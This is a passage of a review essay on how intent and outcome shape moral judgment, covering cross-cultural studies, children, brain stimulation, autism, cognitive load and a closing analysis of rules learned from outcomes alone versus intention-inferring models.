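| Yasawans | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Indo-Fijians | 1.67 | 0.82 | 1.23 | 0.68 |
| North Americans | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

(The figures are points on the scale, worked out from the differences that McNamara and colleagues report.)

In ratings of badness, intent counted about twice as much as outcome among both Indo-Fijians and North Americans, but only about 0.7 times as much among Yasawans. These ratios are safer to compare than differences in scale points, because a group that avoids the ends of the scale will show smaller effects of both intent and outcome. The ratios also make it hard to explain the Yasawan pattern by collectivism, since Indo-Fijian life also centres on family and community.

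Even the Yasawans gave some weight to intent. They rated an intentional harm 0.29 points worse than an accidental one and 0.39 points more deserving of punishment.

Yasawans may also have doubted that the accidents were accidental. When McNamara and colleagues asked whether the agent had acted on purpose, Yasawans rated the accidental versions near the middle of the scale, more than a point further from "by accident" than either of the other groups did. The researchers point to Yasawan beliefs about sorcery, in which someone's hidden intention may lie behind an illness or a death. A person who condemns an agent for a suspected hidden purpose is still judging by intent.

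### What a null result in a small sample means

On Yasawa, the 2016 study found no significant effect of intent, while the larger study found a small one. The results are compatible because the first study could have missed a small effect.

McNamara and colleagues note that 66 of the 322 people in the 2016 study were Yasawans, which leaves an average of about 28 for each of the other nine societies. Each person heard only one version of the theft story, so in a typical society about 14 people heard a high-intent version and 14 a low-intent one. With groups this small, the margin of error for the difference between them is roughly three quarters of a standard deviation in either direction. Such a comparison would detect a true difference four times out of five only if that difference exceeded one standard deviation. The study could therefore have missed a sizeable effect of intent on how the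 Hadza or the Himba judged theft.

Combining all four stories gives a more precise estimate. Curtin and colleagues put the difference between ratings of high-intent and low-intent acts at 0.08 standard deviations on Yasawa, compared with 1.35 in Los Angeles. The 66 Yasawans gave about 132 sets of ratings for each kind of act, so the margin of error for their difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation if the answers are treated as independent. This is good evidence that intent mattered much less on Yasawa than in Los Angeles, but it does not rule out a small effect of intent there.

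### Prompting people to think about thoughts

In a second study, McNamara and colleagues tried to change how much attention people paid to minds. Before hearing each story, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God would want or not want from them. They also said whether God could reward or punish them for these. The Yasawans answered the same questions about local ancestor spirits.

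After listing thoughts, Yasawans rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse, and almost a full point more deserving of punishment, than after listing actions. They now wanted more punishment for a failed attempt than for an accident. The prompts did not significantly change their ratings of accidents, or any of the Canadians' ratings.

McNamara and colleagues conclude that Yasawans can use intent in moral judgment but think of it less readily. The effect on failed attempts is large, but there are two reasons for caution. The overall test of whether the prompts affected the two groups' use of intent differently was significant for badness but not for punishment. The thought prompt also had people consider whether God punishes bad thoughts, so it did more than direct their attention to minds. Someone who has just listed punishable thoughts may be more willing to punish a man who had a bad intention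 but did no harm. A prompt about other people's thoughts that didn't mention God or punishment would separate these explanations.

The experiment also had no neutral prompt, so it can't show how much of the difference came from thinking about thoughts and how much from thinking about actions.

### Kinship, feuds and strict liability

Opacity norms occur in only some of the places where intent seems to matter less. Curtin and colleagues proposed a broader explanation, kinship intensity. It is high where people live in extended families or clans, often marry cousins and own land jointly with relatives, and low where couples set up their own households away from both families.

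Researchers have suggested several reasons why intensive kinship might make intent less important. If everyone knows who a man's relatives are and what he owes them, knowing his private thoughts may add little to their ability to predict what he will do. A rule that ignores intent may also prevent feuds. Suppose a man from one clan kills a man from another. Both clans may agree about what happened, but his clan will call it an accident, the victim's clan will call it murder, and neither trusts the other to judge. They can settle more easily if compensation depends only on the death. Finally, intensive kinship may sharpen the line between relatives and outsiders, and people may pay less attention to the minds of outsiders.

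To test the link, Curtin and colleagues asked an ethnographer from each of the ten sites about nine kinship practices, without telling them the hypothesis, and combined the answers into an index of kinship intensity. They then reanalysed the 2016 ratings. At average kinship intensity, high intent made judgments of theft 0.94 standard deviations harsher. At one standard deviation above average, the effect was 0.41. For physical harm it fell from 0.81 to 0.51, and for poisoning from 0.60 to 0.38. The change for forbidden food was not significant. Excuses for hitting someone also made less difference where kinship was more intensive.

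Kinship intensity varies only between societies, so there are ten data points for its effect, however many people answered. The statistical model allows societies to differ in overall harshness, but not in how much intent matters to them for reasons other than kinship, so the margins of error on these estimates are too small. Curtin and colleagues also registered their hypothesis after some preliminary analysis, and they acknowledge that something else that varies with kinship could be responsible.

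Some details don't fit well either. Curtin and colleagues say that people in the two societies with the most intensive kinship, Yasawa and Sursurunga, judged high-intent and low-intent harms about equally harshly. But they report a large difference for Sursurunga, 0.85 standard deviations. Indo-Fijians, whom they did not score on the index, also fit poorly. They have strong family networks, yet when they rated badness, they gave intent as much weight relative to outcome as North Americans did.

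Curtin and colleagues also searched ethnographies of 146 societies for strict liability, which they coded as similar treatment of intentional and accidental harm. They found enough information on only 38 societies. Strict liability was present in 16, absent in 12 and intermediate or unclear in 10. Among the Suku of Congo, for example, a killer's group owed two slaves whether the death was premeditated or accidental. Strict liability was somewhat more common where kinship was intensive, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance (p = .39).

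Three quarters of the strict liability cases concerned deaths, so the records provide little evidence about lesser harms. The coding is also debatable. Curtin and colleagues count strict liability as present among the Northern Paiute of the United States, who demanded payment for both accidental and deliberate killings. But the passage they quote adds that the victim's side was more likely to accept payment if the death was accidental, so intent evidently still affected how they responded.

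### Whether the ratings can be compared

The anthropologist Dan Sperber criticised the 2016 study soon after it appeared, in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (Cognition and Culture). He doubted that words such as "bad", "on purpose" and "punishment" mean nearly the same thing in all ten societies, so he questioned whether it makes sense to compare the numbers. He also complained that the paper contained too little ethnography to explain how participants understood the stories or the task.

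His main example was Yasawa, where people had given similar, mild ratings regardless of the wrong or the intent. They might have thought that pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. The theft story was also about strangers, whereas nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else. Other research there had found that villagers think it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from one another. The theft story is particularly important because theft contributed most to the differences between societies in the effect of intent.

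Clark Barrett replied that many of the criticisms were fair, and that some or all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories. He defended the decision to measure first and explain later, since the team could easily have attached a plausible but wrong explanation to the data. He also argued that the ratings did capture moral judgments. People who called an act very bad also wanted the man who did it punished and expected others to think badly of him, which they would not do if they meant "bad" as in "bad fish".

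Later results answer part of Sperber's objection. Yasawans accepted self-defence and necessity as excuses in the 2016 study, and in 2019 they rated an accident 0.81 points worse than a harmless act, so they were not just pointing to the middle of the scale. His point about the theft story still stands. The objection also matters more for comparisons between societies than for comparisons within one. Researchers can show that intent affects judgment on Yasawa by comparing Yasawans who heard different versions, but to show that it matters three times as much in Los Angeles, they have to assume that people in both places use the scale in the same way.

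Sperber wanted fieldworkers to begin with simpler questions, such as which harms people in a society judge differently when the harm is accidental, and whether they condemn an intention that nobody carries out. Experiments designed for each place would then test whether people's own judgments follow the rules they state.

### Differences between societies or between situations

Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue against ranking whole societies by how much they care about minds. Clark Barrett led the 2016 study and worked on the kinship paper, so the dispute is partly about how to interpret his own data.

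Barrett and Saxe separate three claims that are easy to confuse. People in some societies might be unable to consider mental states in moral judgment, might think it improper to do so, or might seldom find it worth the effort. Barrett and Saxe find no good evidence of a society that disregards mental states entirely. Opacity norms, which treat other people's minds as unknowable, don't show an inability either. The Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea say that minds are unknowable, but Ku Waru parents and children talk about lying and deceit much more often than North American families do. People who warn each other that a speaker may be hiding his intentions are clearly thinking about intentions.

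Barrett and Saxe argue that the weight people give to intent varies more between situations within a society than between societies. In parts of Madagascar, people believe that incest brings failed crops and the deaths of children even if the couple did not know they were related. But when someone breaks a neighbour's bucket or kills a neighbour's chicken, the same people distinguish accidents from deliberate acts. An apology and repayment are enough for an accident, while a deliberate act leads to a village assembly and extra damages. Americans also tend to ignore intent for some offences, such as speeding.

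The statistics in the 2016 study support its conclusion less clearly than it suggests. The study reports that societies differed about twice as much in how they judged particular wrongs as in how much intent affected their judgments. But the first figure measures how harshly each society judged theft or poisoning, regardless of intent. The relevant figures are those for variation in the effect of intent.

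| Source of variation in the effect of intent | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| The society | 0.26 |
| The kind of wrong | 0.25 |
| The particular combination of society and wrong | 0.23 |

The three figures are almost equal, although the last comes from a separate model, so it is only roughly comparable. They support the view that no ranking of societies can describe the whole pattern, but they also suggest that, on average, some societies give more weight to intent than others.

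How much intent matters also depends on the purpose of the judgment. Enga village courts in Papua New Guinea usually ignore intent when they arrange compensation after an accident or a first offence, because they want to restore peace between people who must keep living together. Serious and repeat offenders go to the state courts, which require evidence of intent. American civil law makes a similar division. Compensatory damages repay a victim's loss and may not require bad intention, while punitive damages punish malicious or reckless conduct.

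People may also disagree about what counts as reasonable care. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may think it careless to put anything into a shared well. They would then condemn the man for negligence, even though he believed the insecticide was harmless. In an experiment that compares only high and low intent, this judgment would look like indifference to his state of mind.

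Kupfer and colleagues take a similar view in their 2026 review, which lists culture and the relationship between the judge and the wrongdoer among several conditions that change how much weight people give to mental states. Strong partisans in the United States, for example, are less willing to accept an accident or a good reason as an excuse when the wrongdoer supports the other side. In a 2024 study by Staples and Plaks that the review cites, people attributed more intention and blame to wrongdoers from another political or racial group than to those from their own, although the information about them was the same. These findings narrow the contrast between societies in one respect, since people within one society can also weigh the same excuse differently depending on whose it is.

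## Evidence from children, the brain, autism and divided attention

Adults on Yasawa and in Los Angeles can think about what another person believes, even if they use that information differently. Psychologists have also studied people who may find it harder to think about others' beliefs, or who have less attention to spare for it: young children, volunteers undergoing magnetic stimulation that disrupts brain activity, autistic people, and adults busy with a second task. If intent and outcome contribute separately to moral judgment, some of these conditions should weaken the influence of one and leave that of the other largely intact.

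### Piaget's ink stains

Piaget told children about two boys. One makes a large ink stain while trying to help his father, and the other makes a small stain while playing with the ink. Younger children tended to think the first boy was naughtier, while older children chose the second. Piaget concluded in 1932 that children move from judging by results to judging by intentions. In his view, young children see wrongdoing as whatever adults punish, and damage is the most visible reason for punishment. He thought intentions begin to matter when children deal with one another as equals and have to consider each other's point of view.

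These stories can't show that young children ignore intent, because the stains also differ in size. A child who cared about intent, but a little more about damage, would give the same answer as one who cared only about damage. *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013) cites later studies with better-controlled stories, in which even three-year-olds took some account of intent.

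They tested 293 children aged four to eight at the Museum of Science in Boston. Each child heard two illustrated stories with the same setting, one about an accident and one about a failed attempt. In one accident, a boy throws a ball towards the box where it belongs but breaks his mother's mirror. In the matching attempt, a boy throws the ball at the mirror, but it lands in the box. The children said whether the boy should be punished and whether he was "a bad, naughty boy". The table shows each child's first answer about the first story, which no earlier answer could have influenced.

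| Story | Naughty | Should be punished |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 34% | 53% |
| Failed attempt | 77% | 56% |

More than twice as many children called the character naughty for a failed attempt as for an accident, which would not happen if they judged only by outcome.

The four-year-olds fit Piaget's description better, but not completely. Across both stories and both questions, they condemned accidents 59% of the time and failed attempts 45% of the time. Yet at every age from four to eight, about 70% of children who heard the attempt first condemned it. Older children judged accidents more mildly than younger children did when the accident came first, and judged attempts more harshly when the attempt came second. Judgments of attempts heard first and accidents heard second did not change with age. Perhaps a failed attempt seems harmless to a small child who has just heard about a broken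 mirror.

The results for four-year-olds are also the least certain. Cushman and colleagues discarded 28% of their answers because the children had misunderstood what the character wanted or did. In a preliminary test, most of these mistakes came from four-year-olds who denied that a boy wanted to break the mirror, although the story said he did.

### Naughtiness and punishment

The children gave outcomes more weight when they judged punishment than when they judged naughtiness, as adults do with punishment and wrongness. Cushman and colleagues measured this difference at each age by adding two gaps: how many more children called the accident punishable than naughty, and how many more called the attempt naughty than punishable. The total was zero at age four, 26 percentage points at five and 46 points at eight.

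Cushman and colleagues argue that children first develop a concept of wrongness based on intent, and that this concept then limits whom they think adults should punish. If children only became better at understanding minds, their judgments of wrongness and punishment should change together, since both depend on knowing what the person being judged wanted.

Older children were less likely than younger ones to want the boy in the accident story punished. Whether a child called him naughty statistically accounted for 98% of this age difference, while answers about punishment accounted for only 27% of the age difference in answers about naughtiness. These percentages do not establish that one concept develops before the other. Each child took part only once, and the age difference was weaker for punishment than for naughtiness, so it was easier to account for a large share of it.

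The order of the questions provides better evidence, because the researchers assigned it at random. When children answered the punishment question first, 52% wanted the boy punished for the accident, compared with 30% when they had just answered the question about naughtiness. Asking about punishment first hardly changed answers about naughtiness (24%, compared with 27%). Deciding that the boy is not naughty seems to make children less willing to punish him, while deciding that he should be punished does not make them call him naughty. The four-year-olds showed no sign of this pattern.

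Cushman and colleagues treat "naughty" as a child's version of "wrong", but they asked whether the character was a bad, naughty boy. Because that question is about the person, children may have been judging his character rather than his act.

It is also unclear why young children condemn attempts before they reliably excuse accidents. Cushman and colleagues suggest that children react early to "bad acts", which may mean familiar kinds of act, such as pushing, or malice itself. In either case, the absence of a bad act would not give children a reason to forgive someone who has caused damage. Adults seem to react similarly to acts, showing physical signs of aversion even when they only pretend to do harm, for example by hitting a plastic baby doll against a table.

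### Whether young children are judging carelessness

Young children often condemn accidents even when they understand that nobody meant any harm, and they judge an accident more harshly if the person was careless. Kupfer and colleagues, citing a 2009 study by Nobes, Panagiotaki and Pawson, suggest that children may condemn an accident because they think the person should have been more careful, not because of the damage alone. For example, if a boy throws a ball near a mirror and damages it, a child may condemn him for taking that risk.

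On this account, young children do consider the agent's state of mind, but they care more about whether he was careful than whether he meant well. This fits the finding that adults infer negligence from bad outcomes. It might also explain the gap between judgments of naughtiness and of punishment, since a child could think a careless boy deserves a penalty without being bad. To rule out this account, researchers would need stories in which the character had plainly taken every reasonable precaution before the accident, a detail missing from the museum stories.

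People between about 60 and 90 also condemn accidental harm more than younger adults do, and they infer more negligence. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that carelessness matters more to children and older people than to other adults. But age alone may not explain the difference among adults, because older people also grew up at a different time, perhaps with stricter ideas about taking care.

### Helpers and hinderers

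Some studies seemed to show that infants make moral evaluations long before they can answer the kind of questions Piaget asked. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and her colleagues showed babies a character trying to climb a hill. One figure helped it up and another pushed it down, and most babies later reached for the helper. In a 2011 study by Hamlin and Karen Wynn, nine-month-olds watched a puppet try to open a box to get a toy, and 75% of them chose the puppet that had helped it.

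Attempts to repeat these findings have often failed. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried the box study twice without reproducing its result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers*, showed infants an animated version of the 2007 study, with detailed advice from Hamlin. Half of the 32 infants reached for the helper.

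The largest test, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, was a coordinated replication of the hill study in 37 laboratories. The analysis included 567 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Among those who saw the helper and hinderer, 49% chose the helper, about the rate expected by chance.

A weaker preference may still exist, or other methods may detect it better. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports that babies looked longer at a helper in a scene about a ball. It suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, and that the ball scene may produce a larger effect than the hill or box scenes.

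Even a reliable preference for helpers would not show that babies judge by intent. The helper means well and also brings about a good result, so a baby who responded only to results would choose the same figure. Studies in which a puppet tries to help or hinder but fails can separate intent from result, and Hamlin has reported that infants respond to these failed attempts. But because the simpler preference for helpers failed to replicate, those results also need a large independent test.

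### The brain region that responds to beliefs

Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. When adults use it, the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, tends to become more active. Researchers can observe this with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in the brain's blood supply.

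In *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) scanned people's brains while they judged stories that varied both what a character believed and what happened. In a typical story, Grace gives her friend a powder that she believes is either sugar or poison, and that is in fact either sugar or poison. The right temporoparietal junction was active in all four versions, but it responded most strongly when Grace believed the powder was poison and it was only sugar, so that her belief was the only reason to condemn her.

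Cushman and colleagues report in their paper on children that the scans also showed more activity in areas linked to mental conflict when people judged an accident than when they judged an intended harm. These areas were no more active when people judged a failed attempt than when they judged a harmless act. This fits the two-process model, in which a bad result conflicts with innocent intent only in accidents. But these areas have other functions too, so their activity doesn't prove that people experienced conflict.

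The temporoparietal junction has other functions too. Young, Dodell-Feder and Saxe (2010), in *What gets the attention of the temporo-parietal junction*, examine the rival idea that the region directs attention. Surprise at the outcome alone doesn't easily explain why the region responded most strongly to failed poisonings, because accidental poisonings are just as unexpected.

Young and Saxe (2008) examined the role of the same brain regions in more detail, and in a separate study they linked activity in the right temporoparietal junction to people's willingness to forgive accidents. Both studies support the original imaging result, but they are not independent replications, because the same group ran the original study.

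### Magnetic stimulation

Brain scans can show that a region is active during a judgment, but not that the judgment depends on it. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) therefore tried to interfere with the region. Transcranial magnetic stimulation uses a magnetic field outside the head to induce an electric current, which briefly disrupts activity in the part of the brain beneath it.

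The study was small, with eight people receiving stimulation before they read the stories and 12 others receiving it at the moment of judgment, according to Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation*. They rated each act from 1 (absolutely forbidden) to 7 (absolutely permissible). Stimulating the right temporoparietal junction made attempted harm seem more permissible than stimulating a control site did. Lametti's *Magnets Can Change Your Moral Values* (2010) reports a difference of about one point. Rebecca Saxe told MIT News that the stimulation biases people's moral judgments but doesn't completely reverse them. Stimulating a nearby region left judgments almost identical to those of people who had received no stimulation.

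If the stimulation makes people give less weight to beliefs, accidents should also seem worse, because an innocent belief is Grace's only excuse for poisoning her friend. Young told Live Science that this happened, but the paper's abstract emphasises attempts, and Cushman and colleagues describe the effect on accidents as inconsistent. (Their paper on children also says that the stimulation made people judge attempts more harshly, which is the opposite of the original result.)

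Later studies partly support the original. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, used weak electric currents instead of magnetic fields. According to the review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, people blamed failed attempts less when the electrodes were set to raise activity on the left side and lower it on the right. This agrees with the magnetic study, but the researchers stimulated both sides at once, so the change on the right may not have caused the effect.

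Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, note that stimulation has mainly affected judgments of attempts in some studies and of accidents in others. They suggest that the region may contribute to moral judgment in more than one way, and that different methods reveal different contributions. That may be true, but small samples would also produce conflicting results. *Disruption on right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation affects moral judgment* (2021) reports an effect whether the stories are in the first or third person. *Rapid rTPJ-driven cortical interactions encode malicious intentions during implicit moral evaluation* (2026) combines magnetic stimulation with recordings of the brain's electrical activity.

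These studies make it likely that the region contributes to moral judgment. They differ too much in method to be exact replications of the 2010 experiment. That experiment had only 20 participants, so the size of the effect it found remains uncertain.

### Autism and accidental harm

Autistic people often have difficulty with theory of mind, so researchers have tested whether they give less weight to intent. *Impaired Theory Of Mind for Moral Judgment in High-Functioning Autism* (Moran, Young and colleagues, 2011) found that autistic adults judged accidental harm to be worse than a comparison group did, but the two groups judged attempted harm similarly. Kupfer and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Tiziana Zalla and others in which autistic participants were more likely than non-autistic ones to consider accidental and intentional harm equally punishable.

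A simple inability to understand beliefs does not explain this. Some of the autistic people who judged by outcomes could identify a character's false beliefs when researchers tested them directly. If they could not use beliefs in moral judgment at all, they should also have judged failed attempts more leniently than other people did, since a failed attempt does no harm.

The difference also depends on how researchers present the story. In a 2019 study by Francesco Margoni and others, autistic people judged by intent much as non-autistic people did when the story made the characters' mental states very noticeable. Autistic people may therefore have trouble noticing subtle information about intent or combining it with a distressing outcome, but can use it when it is clear.

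Kupfer and colleagues raise another possibility, that some autistic people think everyone has a duty to avoid causing harm and so treat accidents as negligence. There is little evidence on this because few studies have asked autistic participants how careless the agent was. These findings do not generalise to every judgment about minds. In the chairman case, for example, autistic adults showed the usual side-effect asymmetry.

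### Judging while distracted

Researchers can also make it harder for adults to think about intent by dividing their attention. In a cognitive load experiment, participants judge a story while doing another task, such as remembering a list of numbers.

Kupfer and colleagues summarise two such experiments, by Marine Buon and others (2013) and Justin Martin and others (2021). People whose attention was divided judged accidental harm more harshly, but they could still say correctly whether the harm was intentional. Martin and others found no comparable effect on attempted harm.

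The distracted participants had therefore noticed the information about intent but given it less weight as an excuse. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that excusing an accident takes more effort because people have to override their reaction to the harm, whereas a failed attempt involves no harm to react to. This fits with other research in which people with better reasoning ability, or a more deliberate style of thinking, tend to forgive accidents more readily.

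The effect could also involve how readers judge the agent's carelessness. A distracted reader may have enough attention left to notice that the harm was an accident, but not enough to consider whether the agent could have prevented it. To test this, researchers would have to ask participants about negligence as well as intent.

Load may reduce the influence of intent more outside the laboratory, where a distracted witness also has to infer what the agent thought.

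### Incriminating and excusing beliefs

An agent's state of mind can count against her or in her favour. People blame Grace if she believes the powder is poison, even when her friend is unharmed, and excuse her if she believes it is sugar, even when her friend dies. If a condition reduced both effects equally, people would judge attempts more leniently and accidents more harshly. Most of the studies instead found a clear change in only one of these judgments.

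| Who is judging | Accidental harm | Attempted harm |
|---|---|---|
| Younger children, compared with older ones (first story only) | Harsher | No clear difference |
| Autistic adults | Harsher | No clear difference |
| Adults under mental load | Harsher | No clear difference |
| Adults after stimulation of the right temporoparietal junction | Inconsistent | More lenient |
| Adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex | No clear difference | More lenient |

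(The last row comes from a 2010 study that Cushman and colleagues cite.)

The table suggests that excusing someone for innocent intent and condemning someone for malicious intent depend on partly different abilities. It also supports the broader claim that intent and outcome make separable contributions to moral judgment, since people can still condemn a harmful result when innocent intent influences them less. But the rows come from studies that asked different questions and used different scales. Effects on attempts may also be missing because nearly everyone already condemned them, which left little room for harsher or milder ratings. A large experiment that tested accidents and attempts under both cognitive load and brain stimulation would be more convincing than this comparison.

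Children and distracted adults judge by outcome more than other adults do, but this does not show that judging by outcome is a mistake. Adults who have time to think and see the lucky and unlucky toymakers side by side often still give them different punishments. The effort a judgment takes also does not determine whether it is right. Similarly, brain studies may explain why a volunteer becomes more lenient towards Grace after magnetic stimulation, but they cannot establish whether Grace deserves that leniency, which is a moral question.

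## How far a rule learned from outcomes alone departs from human verdicts

When Grace gives her friend sugar that she believes is poison, the friend comes to no harm. The outcome is the same as if Grace had simply sweetened a drink, yet people judge the two cases very differently. A rule for human verdicts learned from past cases can use only what the records contain, so if they contain only outcomes, the rule cannot distinguish these two cases.

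### What three learners can tell apart

Suppose three learners, human or computer, study the same large set of acts and people's verdicts on them. Each looks for a rule that reproduces the verdicts. The outcome learner knows only what happened to the victim. The event learner has the event record, the observable sequence of states and actions. The mental-state learner has the same record and also infers from it what the agent believed, wanted and planned.

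The table shows whether each learner can give different verdicts to two cases that people have judged differently.

| Pair of cases | Outcome learner | Event learner | Mental-state learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenny's partner is burned or unhurt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jenny's weld or another piece of metal burns the partner | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evan pulls a lever or Jeff leaves one alone | No | Yes | Yes |
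| Frank pushes the man or Evan pulls a lever | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ned needs the man's body to stop the train or Oscar does not | No | Yes, because the tracks differ | Yes |
| Grace believes the powder is sugar or poison | No | Only if her behaviour shows it | Yes, if it infers her belief correctly |
| Brown's rival lives or dies of the hazelnuts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means only that the learner can give different verdicts, not that it will give the right ones. More Americans let Brown off when his rival died of the hazelnuts than when the rival lived. The outcome learner could match this pattern by treating a death as less serious than no death, but it would then be too lenient towards every successful poisoner.

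The event learner has a similar problem with Ned and Oscar. It can separate them because Oscar's side track has a heavy object on it, but it may learn a rule about objects on tracks, which would not help with the zookeeper who poisons animals to stop a parasite. To capture what Ned and the zookeeper have in common, a learner has to represent that both must cause the harm to achieve their goals.

### A ceiling for outcome rules

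In a balanced factorial design, every combination of factors occurs equally often, so we can calculate the best the outcome learner could do.

Suppose its rule predicts a rating of *a* for every story in which someone gets hurt. Let *y* be the actual rating of a story, and let *m* be the average rating of the *n* stories of this kind. The squared errors then add up to

Σ(*y* − *a*)² = Σ(*y* − *m*)² + *n*(*m* − *a*)².

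The last term is never negative, so the rule does best when *a* equals *m*. The same reasoning applies to the stories where nobody gets hurt. The best outcome rule therefore predicts the average of each group, and the variance these two averages explain is the main effect of the outcome. The outcome provides no indirect information about intent, because malicious beliefs are equally common in stories with and without an injury.

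A rule learned from outcomes alone can therefore explain no more of the variance in Cushman's data than the outcome does, which is 3% for wrongness and 22% for blame. Its predictions could correlate with the average ratings at no more than about 0.17 for wrongness and 0.47 for blame. In his third experiment, the victim is always harmed, so the rule can explain none of the variance.

| Question | Outcome learner, Experiments 1 and 2 | Outcome learner, Experiment 3 | Event learner, Experiment 3 | Mental-state learner, Experiment 3 |
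|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 3% | 0% | 6% | 88% |
| Blame | 22% | 0% | 56% | 84% |
| Punishment | 20% | 0% | 36% | 82% |

(The event learner's figures assume that nothing in the agent's visible behaviour reveals beliefs or desires. The last column adds up the shares for belief, desire and cause, and assumes that the learner infers all of them correctly.)

A learner that had information about whose metal burned Jenny's partner, but none about Jenny's mind, could still explain more than half of the variance in blame judgments. However, it would predict wrongness judgments almost as badly as the outcome learner.

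The ceilings apply to a rule that gives one verdict for injury and another for no injury. A more flexible outcome rule could treat a burned hand differently from a broken ankle. Cushman's test statistics, which show how much the effect of the outcome varied between situations, imply that such a rule could explain at most about 6% of the variance in the stories' average wrongness and 27% in their average blame. Either kind of rule would explain less of the variance in individual answers.

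A more important limit is that Cushman made intent independent of outcome. This let him measure their effects separately, but it also gave his stories far more failed attempts and accidents than ordinary life has. Outside the laboratory, people who try to cause harm are more likely to cause it than people who don't, so the outcome is evidence of intent.

### When intent and outcome go together

In an invented population of 1,000 acts, 100 are malicious and 900 are innocent. Eighty of the malicious acts succeed, and 45 of the innocent ones cause accidents.

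| | Harm | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Suppose people condemn all 100 malicious acts and none of the 900 innocent ones. A rule that condemns every harmful act agrees with them about the 80 successful attacks and the 855 harmless innocent acts, or 93.5% of cases. But 45 of the 125 acts it condemns, or 36%, are accidents, and it condemns none of the 20 failed attacks.

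The average agreement is high because most acts are easy to judge. In 855 of the 935 agreements, nobody meant any harm and nobody got hurt. A rule that never condemned anyone would agree with people 90% of the time. The outcome rule disagrees with people in all 65 cases where intent and outcome conflict. Training it on more cases from the same population would not help, because most harmful acts would still be malicious and most harmless ones would not.

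The share of variance explained can mislead in the same way. Here the outcome explains 46% of the variance in people's verdicts, but it would explain none if the four kinds of case were equally common, even though people would be judging by the same standards. A high score on ordinary cases therefore doesn't show that a rule captures what people care about.

It also doesn't show that the rule will keep working when circumstances change. Let *q* be the proportion of malicious acts, *s* the proportion of them that succeed, and *r* the proportion of innocent acts that cause accidents. The outcome rule disagrees with people in

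*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*r*

of cases. Suppose better locks and faster ambulances reduce the number of successful attacks from 80 to 20, while accidents stay the same. The rule now disagrees in 12.5% of cases, so it does worse than a rule that never condemns anyone. People are no more or less malicious than before, and their moral views haven't changed.

The example exaggerates the contrast by assuming that people ignore outcomes altogether. If the question were about blame or punishment, many would also fault the people who caused some of the 45 accidents, particularly those who seemed careless, and the outcome rule would match their answers more closely.

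### A model that infers intentions

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a computer model that works like the mental-state learner. It represents a decision as a diagram of what the agent can do, what would follow, and how much the agent values each result. The model uses this diagram to calculate the best plan and the results the agent should foresee.

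To separate intended results from side effects, the model removes part of the diagram and checks whether the best plan changes. Denise would still turn the train if the one person on the side track weren't there, so that person's death is a side effect. She would not turn it if the five people weren't there, so saving them is what she intends. In Ned's case, the model classifies the train hitting the man as intended but not the man's death, because the train would slow down even if he survived.

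An observer usually doesn't know what the agent values, so the model works backwards from the action with Bayes' rule. Once the action is known, the probability of any particular combination of desires, norms and intention is proportional to

P(*D*, *N*) × P(*I* | *D*, *N*) × P(*A* | *I*).

Here *D* is the agent's desires, *N* the norms he follows, *I* his intention and *A* his action. The model starts with assumptions about which desires and norms are common. It then gives more weight to those that would have led to the observed action.

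The last step predicts how likely people are to call the action permissible. If *h* is the probability that the agent intended harm, and *d* is the number of lives saved minus the number lost, the prediction is

0.8 × 1/(1 + e^(−7(0.3 − *h*))) + 0.2 × 1/(1 + e^(−0.3*d*)).

The first part falls as the suspicion of harmful intent grows, and the second part rises with the number of lives saved. Suppose a man saves five people but causes one death, so that *d* is 4. The formula gives 0.87 if the observer is sure that he did not intend harm, and 0.16 if the observer is sure that he did. An outcome rule would have to give both cases the same number, because the end result is the same.

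Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors compared the model's predictions with the judgments of 100 online participants on 11 versions of the switch dilemma. Each track had one, two or five strangers on it, or the agent's brother. Participants found it highly impermissible for the agent to save one stranger by killing two, and inferred that he wanted to kill the two. They found it permissible for him to save his brother by killing two strangers, and inferred that he thought loved ones should matter more. Overall, the model's predictions correlated with participants' answers at 0.97.

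This close fit is weak evidence that the model needs intentions. A different combination of people lives and dies in each of the 11 versions, so a table listing a verdict for each end result could match all 11 average permissibility ratings perfectly. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also plotted predictions based on intention alone and on lives alone, but reported no separate correlations for them. The loop case is a better test of intention because the number of deaths is the same as in the switch case, but they checked only that the model predicts lower approval for the loop case, not how much lower.

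### Learning whether a rule bans acts or results

The distinction between intended results and side effects is built into that model. A learner might instead have to discover from examples which distinctions matter. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), studied how people do this for the distinction between causing a result and letting it happen.

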